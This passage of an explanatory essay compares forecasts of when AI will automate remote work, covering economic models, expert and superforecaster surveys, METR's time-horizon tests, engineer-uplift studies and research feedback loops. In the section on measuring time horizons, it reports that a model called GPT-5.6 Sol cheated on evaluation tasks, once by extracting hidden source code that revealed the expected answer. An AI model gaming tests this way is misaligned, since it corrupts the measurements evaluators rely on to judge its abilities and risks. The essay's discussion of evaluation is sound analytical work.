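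The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one take the growth of compute from a separate projection. *GATE* instead calculates investment within the model. If AI earns high returns, investors have a reason to buy more chips, which makes AI better and raises output again. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make expanding quickly more expensive than expanding slowly. Without them, investors who foresaw huge profits might build a decade's worth of chip factories almost at once.

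Each run of GATE produces a path for investment, automation and growth under one set of assumptions. The paper presents GATE as a way to explore many scenarios, and the model's online version lets users change the assumptions and try out policies. To turn these paths into a forecast, someone would have to say how likely each set of assumptions is.

GATE also has the weakness that worried Erdil in 2023. If scaling never produces some essential skill, the model will predict automation too early, no matter how well it models investment.

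How much automation would speed up growth is also uncertain. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI that matched people at everything would make the economy grow by more than 30% a year. His median estimate for when growth would exceed 5% a year was 10 to 15 years away, while Erdil's was about 35 years away.

### Whether 2026 moved the long view

Erdil told Barnett that revenue growth had changed his mind more than any test of mathematics or reasoning. In 2023 he had imagined leading AI companies earning around $30 billion a year by 2033. By early 2025 he thought his forecasts for both revenue and mathematics had been too pessimistic, and he put the automation of remote work 30 years away instead of 40. In his essay, which Epoch published about a month after the podcast, he put it 20 years away. He didn't explain the further drop, which suggests his median is only a rough guide to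 his views.

Revenue then grew far faster than Erdil expected. By Wiblin's figures, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026, and together with OpenAI it was on course to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. Over six months, their combined revenue had grown at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. If it reaches $200 billion, the next doubling takes six months, and growth then slows by Erdil's 30% per doubling, revenue would reach his $20 trillion in about 2038. The comparison is rough because he applied the rule to NVIDIA, but it moves his date about seven years earlier without changing his method.

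Erdil's expectation about revenue per chip also looks wrong. In April 2025, AI revenue was about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, roughly the same as in early 2023. He saw no reason for it to rise dramatically before AI had automated most of the economy, and wouldn't have been surprised if it fell. But in the first half of 2026, the two companies' revenue grew more than twice as fast as the world's AI compute. The cost of renting an older NVIDIA chip, which would normally have fallen, rose by 50% after December. Some of the extra revenue may come from the two companies using a larger share of the world's chips, but the rise in rents suggests that each chip has also become more valuable.

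Erdil had also guessed that AI's next big advance would probably not be the ability to act independently. But late in 2025, programmers began to trust AI agents with long projects. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for this change than more data, more compute and more training on tasks that a computer can check. That counts against the idea that agents needed a new kind of design, at least for coding. AI was still bad at running a shop or a café in mid-2026, which fits Erdil's view that coding is a poor guide to other work.

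Erdil doesn't seem to have published a new date in 2026. Other cautious forecasters have changed their minds about particular abilities. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that making agents work would take another decade, but two months later he said they were transforming his profession. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* conceded that a guess made a month earlier, in early 2026, was too low. The guess was that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Neither change is a new forecast of when all remote work will be automated.

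Barnett had already objected in March 2025 that whenever sceptics propose a test AI supposedly can't pass, AI soon passes it. On one set of graduate-level science questions, AI went from doing little better than guessing to outperforming human experts within about a year. In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu stressed that reasoning models hadn't produced a single interesting mathematical idea, but an OpenAI model has since disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

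Erdil replies that such tests were never the right measure. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but the connection is weaker for AI. He also thinks that each time AI solves a puzzle, another turns up that people find no harder and AI still can't do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* makes the related argument that extrapolating from what AI can do today has a poor record, and that it is better to reason from basic quantities such as the brain's computing power. But that approach gives no clear date either. Kurzweil compared computers with a single brain and got 2029, while Erdil compared them with all the brains in the world and got the mid-2040s. The argument against extrapolating from current abilities also weakens Erdil's own use of the Pokémon and password failures, since those too are facts about what AI could do at one moment.

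His answer is reasonable because he accepts another measure, revenue, though so far it has counted against him. Soon after the 2023 debate, he and Kokotajlo also found a more personal test. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but can't program well enough to run them. Kokotajlo expected that within four years AI would be able to replace the engineers he would need. By his account, Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within fifteen. If AI could do this in four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it couldn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. By early 2026, programmers were getting entire applications from a single short prompt, so Kokotajlo will probably be proved right.

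## The case for pooling many people's judgement

Kokotajlo and Erdil have each studied AI timelines for years, yet in 2025 their predicted dates were still more than a decade apart. An outsider who can't check their models has little reason to trust one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks many informed people the same precise questions, records their answers and scores them when events allow. Its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, he wants its expert panel to give the debate precise predictions instead of "overconfident proclamations".

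In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, makes a more modest case. She argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on some forecast, usually an unstated one. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model, but without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Lifland gave titotal a similar answer, though he was defending a model.

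Pooling forecasts also helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If 100 people are each typically off by 20 years, and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 2 years (20 ÷ √100). But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so if all 100 also tend to guess ten years too late, the average will be about ten years late.

### Four ways to collect forecasts

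The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. Its 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological risk. Most superforecasters earn the title in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions that resolve fairly soon. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and reasons in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. They couldn't wait decades to score the long-run questions, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it also rewards guessing the common opinion.

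Far fewer than 169 people forecast AGI. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the two main questions, along with five AI specialists on one and nine on the other. The superforecasters' answers converged during the tournament. On the question that five specialists answered, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters but tripled among the specialists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of roughly monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a pooled forecast can move just because different people are forecasting. LEAP avoids this problem by asking the same people again.

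LEAP has already repeated one question, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists answer on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In spring 2026 the institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with the same people's answers from nine months earlier. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so both groups had changed their minds slightly.

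AI Impacts asks many more people, but doesn't follow the same individuals over time. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed its newest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents. It pays participants and keeps the invitation vague, so that those worried about AI have no special reason to accept. It also tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer.

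A 10% response rate could still bias the results, and the known biases point in different directions. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

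Metaculus lets anyone forecast and change their answer while a question is open. Around 1,800 people have answered its question on "weakly general" AI, and around 1,900 have answered its question on a stronger form of AGI. Unlike the results of an annual survey, its forecasts can change within hours of news, but the people forecasting may differ from one year to the next.

### What the groups expect

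| Group and date of answers | Event | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI, including physical tasks | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
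| Metaculus, July 2026 | The stronger AGI question | October 2032 | None |

The condition on the LEAP dates makes them look earlier than the panel's actual view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, there is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, some 25 years later than Metaculus's date for its stronger question. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate questions don't strictly multiply.)

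LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The AI researchers' date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI, even though HLMI includes physical tasks and so should arrive later. The researchers also answered more than a year before the panel, and most forecasters who changed their dates in between moved them earlier.

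Part of the explanation may be that LEAP's AGI must be on sale and most of the panel must recognise it, while AI Impacts asks only what is feasible. The two groups also consist of different people, which can matter more than the definition. In October 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test, along with tests of knowledge, programming and game playing. These criteria are harder to meet than those in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI and easier than those in its stronger question. Metaculus's medians for its two questions were then 2028 and 2040, so its users expected even the harder event 20 years before the superforecasters expected their easier one.

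Groups of proven forecasters also disagree with each other, so a government that decided to trust skilled forecasters would still have to choose which ones. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a 31% chance that by 2030 an AI could pass a demanding Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. The tournament's superforecasters had given about a 5% chance that an AI would pass a different Turing test by 2035.

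### How wording and averaging change the answer

The same group can also give very different dates depending on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how likely an event is within a set time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asks the other half how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a settled forecast would give equivalent answers either way. But in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who gave a number of years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

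Earlier surveys found the same pattern. Perhaps suggesting 50 years makes a long wait seem normal, or perhaps people hesitate to give a high probability to something so strange. Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. Its published date of 2047 combines answers from two groups that were 17 years apart. LEAP seems to ask for years rather than probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates, so this effect can't explain why its experts give later dates than the AI researchers.

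The pooled forecast also depends on which average is used. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and takes the mean of the curves. A few very confident people can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If three people give HLMI a 1%, 20% and 90% chance by 2048, the mean is 37% but the median is 20%.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports the median expert's forecast instead, and combines answers about tasks with answers about occupations, which gave much later dates. In this analysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less. The 50% date of 2047 alone would give readers a very different idea of what AI researchers think.

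LEAP's first survey had a different problem, which was that the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to one question. Panellists had to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for progress so far. The institute at first presented these shares as the chances of the scenarios. But a panellist who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress, and 70% something slower, isn't giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report after titotal and another reader objected.

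LEAP's AGI question also depends on what panellists will say in future, though they are properly asked for the chance that a majority will agree. The institute can then settle the question without a checklist of tests that AI might pass while still being unable to do most jobs. But panellists have to forecast their colleagues' standards as well as the technology, and those standards may rise as AI improves.

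### What the superforecasters' own numbers implied

In May 2023, Epoch released the Direct Approach, a timeline model that works like Cotra's but replaces her biological anchors with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that describe how a language model's errors shrink as compute grows. Epoch extended them to estimate how much compute AI would need to match people at a task important enough to transform the economy.

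Hadshar replaced Epoch's default values for three of the model's inputs with forecasts the tournament had already collected, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares the results with what forecasters said in a survey after the tournament.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6x to 4.5x | 1.2x to 1.6x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
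| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070, asked directly | – | 13% | 25% |

Growth in spending affected the model's dates most, with algorithms close behind. If spending grew by 11% every year, the top of the superforecasters' range, the largest training run would cost about 15 times as much in 2050 as in 2024. At 34%, the bottom of Epoch's range, it would cost about 2,000 times as much. Several teams thought costs had already levelled off, and some members of one team suspected the recent spending was "just researchers showing off".

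Even with these cautious inputs, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070, about 14 times the superforecasters' direct estimate. Much of the gap is reasonable because the two numbers describe different events. The model forecasts when someone could train a sufficiently capable AI, while the survey defined transformative AI as world output in some year rising more than 15% above its previous peak. Output has never grown nearly that fast, and someone could expect very capable AI while doubting that regulators, customers and supply chains would allow such growth.

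The survey's AGI question, which was mainly about cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, helps to separate these doubts. The fall in the superforecasters' figures from 53% to 13% mostly reflects doubt that the model is right about when such AI will exist, and the fall from 13% to 3.75% reflects doubt about growth. If each event requires the one before it, their answers imply about a 25% chance of AGI given the event in the model, and a 29% chance of explosive growth given AGI. The experts' answers imply about 38% and 64%. The two groups therefore disagreed more about AGI's effect on the economy than about whether the model could predict AGI.

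A sceptic could defend the superforecasters' 25%. Teams in the tournament argued that AI might run short of training data or need new breakthroughs, and that wars, recessions or deliberate slowdowns might delay it. Epoch's model omits most of these possibilities, and Epoch presented the results as an illustration of what extrapolation predicts, not as its staff's considered view. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives only about a 35% chance by 2070.

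The direct answers are also inconsistent with each other. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen before 2100. The second figure can't be lower, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. AI specialists made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. During the tournament, superforecasters had also given a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would say so by 2100. A 13% chance of AGI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with those forecasts, even though fewer people answered the Bostrom question.

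These contradictions suggest that people hadn't thought much about their answers to the later survey, which had no teamwork and no reward for accuracy. The forecasts of spending and algorithms came out of four months of structured discussion and concern quantities that people can look up. For the date when capable AI will exist, the model's 53% therefore seems to deserve more weight than the 13%, though not full weight, because it assumes that the model is right. Weighting the two numbers equally gives 33%. The model offers little reason to reject the 3.75% for explosive growth, because it doesn't forecast growth.

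The inputs were probably too low. Epoch's newer estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, is nearly double the top of the superforecasters' range. Their forecast didn't quite fail, because the tournament asked about image recognition rather than frontier models. But the newer estimate implies that a forecaster who accepted the model in 2022 should have expected transformative AI sooner than 2065.

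LEAP's superforecasters now give earlier dates when asked directly. They put an 80% chance on agreement on AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if that happens, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. With the 2022 inputs, the Direct Approach had given 38% by 2050. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the events differ and the newer forecasters had seen four more years of progress. Still, superforecasters have moved much closer to what the earlier group's own numbers implied.

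### Many people, a few minutes each

AI Impacts' figures partly support the AI Futures Project's complaint that most survey respondents seem not to have thought hard about AGI. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects besides AGI. In 2023, about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

The institute replies that LEAP's panellists do more work than that. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. This is considerably better than a quick poll, and the written reasons let readers see why people disagree. But each survey covers several subjects, so a panellist may still spend less than ten minutes on the date of AGI, which is too little time to build or check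 a timeline model.

More time doesn't guarantee agreement, as the debate between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil showed. A large survey at least shows how common each view is, and one person's bug can't shift its result by nine months. But a survey can't remove a mistake that most respondents share. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. The 2023 survey had 1,714 answers to the HLMI question, so chance can hardly explain a change that large. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed many researchers' minds at once, and asking ten times as many people in 2022 wouldn't have revealed the change in advance.

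LEAP's short-run questions also show how far the panel's forecasts are from those of the specialists' models. In April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. At Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster expected it to reach 8 hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Either the panellists had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or many of them didn't know how fast the trend was.

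Questions like this will have answers within a few years, so the institute can find out which panellists were most accurate and look at their longer-run forecasts. It said in its report on the fourth survey that it looked forward to doing this. Nobody has yet shown that skill at short-run questions carries over to forecasting AGI, but if it does, the panel's most useful forecast may come from a few of its members rather than from its median.

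## Where the forecasters disagree, and what the evidence says

Much of the difference between early and late forecasts comes from disputes about current AI. Forecasters disagree about whether AI that passes tests can do real work, how much it speeds up engineers, and whether AI research can keep accelerating as AI does more of it. Researchers gathered a lot of evidence on all three questions in 2026, some of it too late to inform the forecasts described so far.

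### Do test tasks stand for real work?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have both used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. Erdil thinks performance on tasks with clear instructions and a score is a poor guide to performance in most jobs. METR's researchers hold views somewhere between these, and their original paper lists many of the limits that critics now cite.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures time horizons using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One task, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes 8 hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean time of the successful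 attempts as each task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

METR fits a curve to each model's results, where t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^k]

The number k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the task length, t, equals the model's horizon, h. In the original study, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks, so it is far from being able to do every 10-hour job it is given.

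Estimating a model's time horizon, h, requires tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results did little to limit how high its time horizon could be. METR came to treat any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

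Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three very different time horizons from the same data, depending on how it scored the cheating attempts.

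| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The middle range is so wide because leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling, so the scoring rule alone could shift a forecast by that much. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other test scores and the long-run trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. That's a sensible way to assess a model's risk, but a forecaster can't use that judgement to check the trend because it's partly based on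 the trend.

METR's plot has another weakness, which affects the shorter horizons too. It treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

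Allowing for difficulty makes recent progress look faster. By Lee's figures, horizons took 21 months to rise tenfold, from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and that rise was mostly through the easy stretch. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. At the pace from o1 to GPT-5, the next tenfold rise would take only about a year, even though it is harder.

The same analysis offers evidence on whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer, which Lifland and titotal could argue about only from intuition. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty. This favours the view that each doubling takes the same time, rather than less time than the one before, at least for tasks of a few hours. Lifland expected the speed-up to be largest for tasks of weeks to years, where METR had no data.

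METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The trend has therefore continued beyond the range of the old tasks. But METR had to estimate how long people would need for the new tasks. Even in the older set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the task lengths were set by an expert instead of measured.

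#### What the tests leave out

A computer can score all of METR's original tasks, and few of them involve scarce resources, mistakes with serious consequences, or other people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR's human testers were a very small sample of its own peers.

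Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. If real work follows that pattern, forecasts based on METR's trend would be too early by a fixed number of months but otherwise sound. The test is limited, though, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

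Their other check used real work from METR's codebase. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR's horizons therefore compare AI with a capable person who is new to the project. On this evidence, a 10-hour horizon corresponds to between half an hour and two hours of work for an expert who knows the project.

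Research also requires deciding what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, then asked the paper's original authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. A second model, tried on one of the papers, did no better.

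Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders already had their own answers, so they may have undervalued a different approach, and few people could write a good conference paper in six days either. Still, the agents failed at the part of the job that test tasks leave out. METR's November update offers similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

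The largest body of evidence from real work comes from AI companies. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its AI completed research tasks of different lengths, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to calculate an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for unclear or impossible requests. METR's 80% horizon, when estimated from a model's ECI score, is about nine hours, or 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

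Much of this gap could come from comparing AI with experts instead of people unfamiliar with the work. If OpenAI's researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's testers would be on the same work, that leaves a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained. At four months per doubling, a constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by three to eleven months.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued for several years, forecasts based on test tasks would be badly wrong. But a few months is too short to be sure. Researchers also choose which tasks to give AI, and as it improves, they probably give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

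A company could settle this by setting aside a fixed sample of real research tasks, recording how long its staff took to do them, and trying each new model on them. People who know the projects would have to judge the results. If the time horizon on those tasks also doubled about every four months for a year, METR's trend would be a good guide to real work, though with a lag. If the horizon took a year or more to double, forecasters should stop using METR's trend to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive.

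### How much does AI speed up engineers now?

The AI Futures Project now gives the most weight in its forecasts to coding uplift, which avoids some of these problems because it concerns the work people actually do. But published estimates of uplift range from AI slowing people down to AI making them 12 times as productive.

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 had the strongest design. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Random assignment matters because developers left to choose would use AI where it helped most, making the comparison misleading. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84x. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

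METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and measured speedups between 1.04x and 1.2x. Its researchers thought these were probably too low because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they didn't take part or held back the tasks where they would miss it most.

Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave a geometric mean productivity multiplier of 4x. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5.

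| Evidence | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | 0.84x |
| METR's later study | Open-source developers with newer tools | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Staff survey, April 2026 | Anthropic employees | 4x |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Anthropic employees with its best internal model | About 12x |

#### Why trials and surveys disagree

Part of the difference is probably real. AI improved a lot between early 2025 and late 2026, and Anthropic's staff use models before anyone else. They also work in a company that has organised much of its software around AI. The developers in the first trial knew their own code so well that AI had less to add.

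People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In the 2025 trial, participants believed their uplift was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, an overestimate of about 1.5x. If Anthropic's employees overestimated by the same factor when they reported 4x in April 2026, their actual uplift was about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, and it could easily be larger for work that people can no longer imagine doing by hand.

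The two methods also measure different things. A trial measures time on tasks that people had already decided to do. Employees who answer a survey may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do before, such as making extra tools and charts. They may also be thinking only of coding. If coding takes up half the job and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

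The choice of average matters too, because a few enthusiasts can raise a mean considerably. Commenters on a forum post by wunan discuss an earlier Anthropic survey of the heaviest users, in which the median uplift was 2x but the mean was over 3x.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR also thought Anthropic's October polls were very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's reasons were that employees had put little effort into their answers and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

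#### What eight times as much code implies

A company's code output is easier to measure than the time its staff save. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

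He asks why anyone would want so much code. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, and every project still needs the other half, then even instant coding would let the researcher complete only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much, so they must either be using code to replace other kinds of work or writing a lot of code that is less valuable than before.

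Readers of Kwa's post found the second explanation plausible. One wrote that AI lets their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but they find good ideas about as often as before. AI also tends to write longer code than people do, which may account for part of the 8x. Kwa's result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the uplift we can infer from the code figure than to a measurement of uplift.

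For Anthropic in spring 2026, an uplift of 2x to 3x seems to fit the evidence better than 1.2x or 4x. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is at the cautious end of that range. Programmers outside the AI companies probably gain less on average, but the Automated Coder depends on what happens inside those companies.

Another trial like METR's would be hard to run, since many engineers would refuse to give up AI. A company could instead release each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before other teams, and compare how much useful work the two groups finish. This would measure the gain from one model to the next. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, the gain should be large enough to see within two or three releases. If the measured gain were close to zero while staff reported another doubling, forecasters could stop relying on the surveys.

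### Can automated research keep accelerating?

If AI makes engineers two or three times as productive, progress could settle at a new, faster pace or keep getting faster because each better AI speeds up the work on the next. Kokotajlo's parameters imply that progress keeps getting faster even without more chips, while Lifland's imply that this feedback slowly fades. Erdil gives only a 10% chance of a large acceleration within ten years without a comparable increase in compute.

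The term "recursive self-improvement" often comes up in these discussions and causes confusion. Two economists writing for METR (2026) found that some people use it for any case of AI helping to improve AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that needs no human help. The economists prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration".

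They had already tried to answer this with seven colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper traces each loop from better AI to more research and back to better AI, estimates how much a 1% increase in one quantity raises the next, and multiplies these estimates around the loop. The rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The two economists call the parameter values very loose, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

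#### The two quantities that decide it

The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

Suppose a company's software becomes twice as efficient, so that it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Under Lifland's December parameters, the company then needs about 24% more research to keep improving its software at the same pace. Progress speeds up if the doubled AI workforce produces more than that, and slows down if it produces less.

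How much extra research they produce depends on whether they have enough compute for their experiments. The table uses the AI Futures Model's formula for combining labour and compute. It gives the two equal weight and leaves out the model's discount for crowding. The parameter ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Gain from doubling today's labour | Gain from doubling labour after it has grown 100-fold | Most that unlimited labour could speed up research |
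|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (ρ = 0) | 41% | 41% | No limit |
| Partly (ρ = −0.15) | 40% | 25% | About 100x |
| Hardly (ρ = −1) | 33% | 0.5% | 2x |

At first, progress accelerates in all three cases, because even the smallest gain, 33%, is more than 24%. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, the acceleration has stopped in the last case and almost stopped in the middle one. An AI company that is speeding up today could be in any of the three cases, so its faster pace is weak evidence about whether the acceleration will last.

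The result is just as sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 instead of about 0.3, the company needs 41% more research for each doubling, and progress doesn't accelerate in any of the three cases. Giving labour less weight also weakens the feedback. In Kwa's simpler timeline model, labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the returns to research, so doubling it would increase research by only about 9% to 27%. Most of that range is below 24%, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that today's feedback isn't strong enough.

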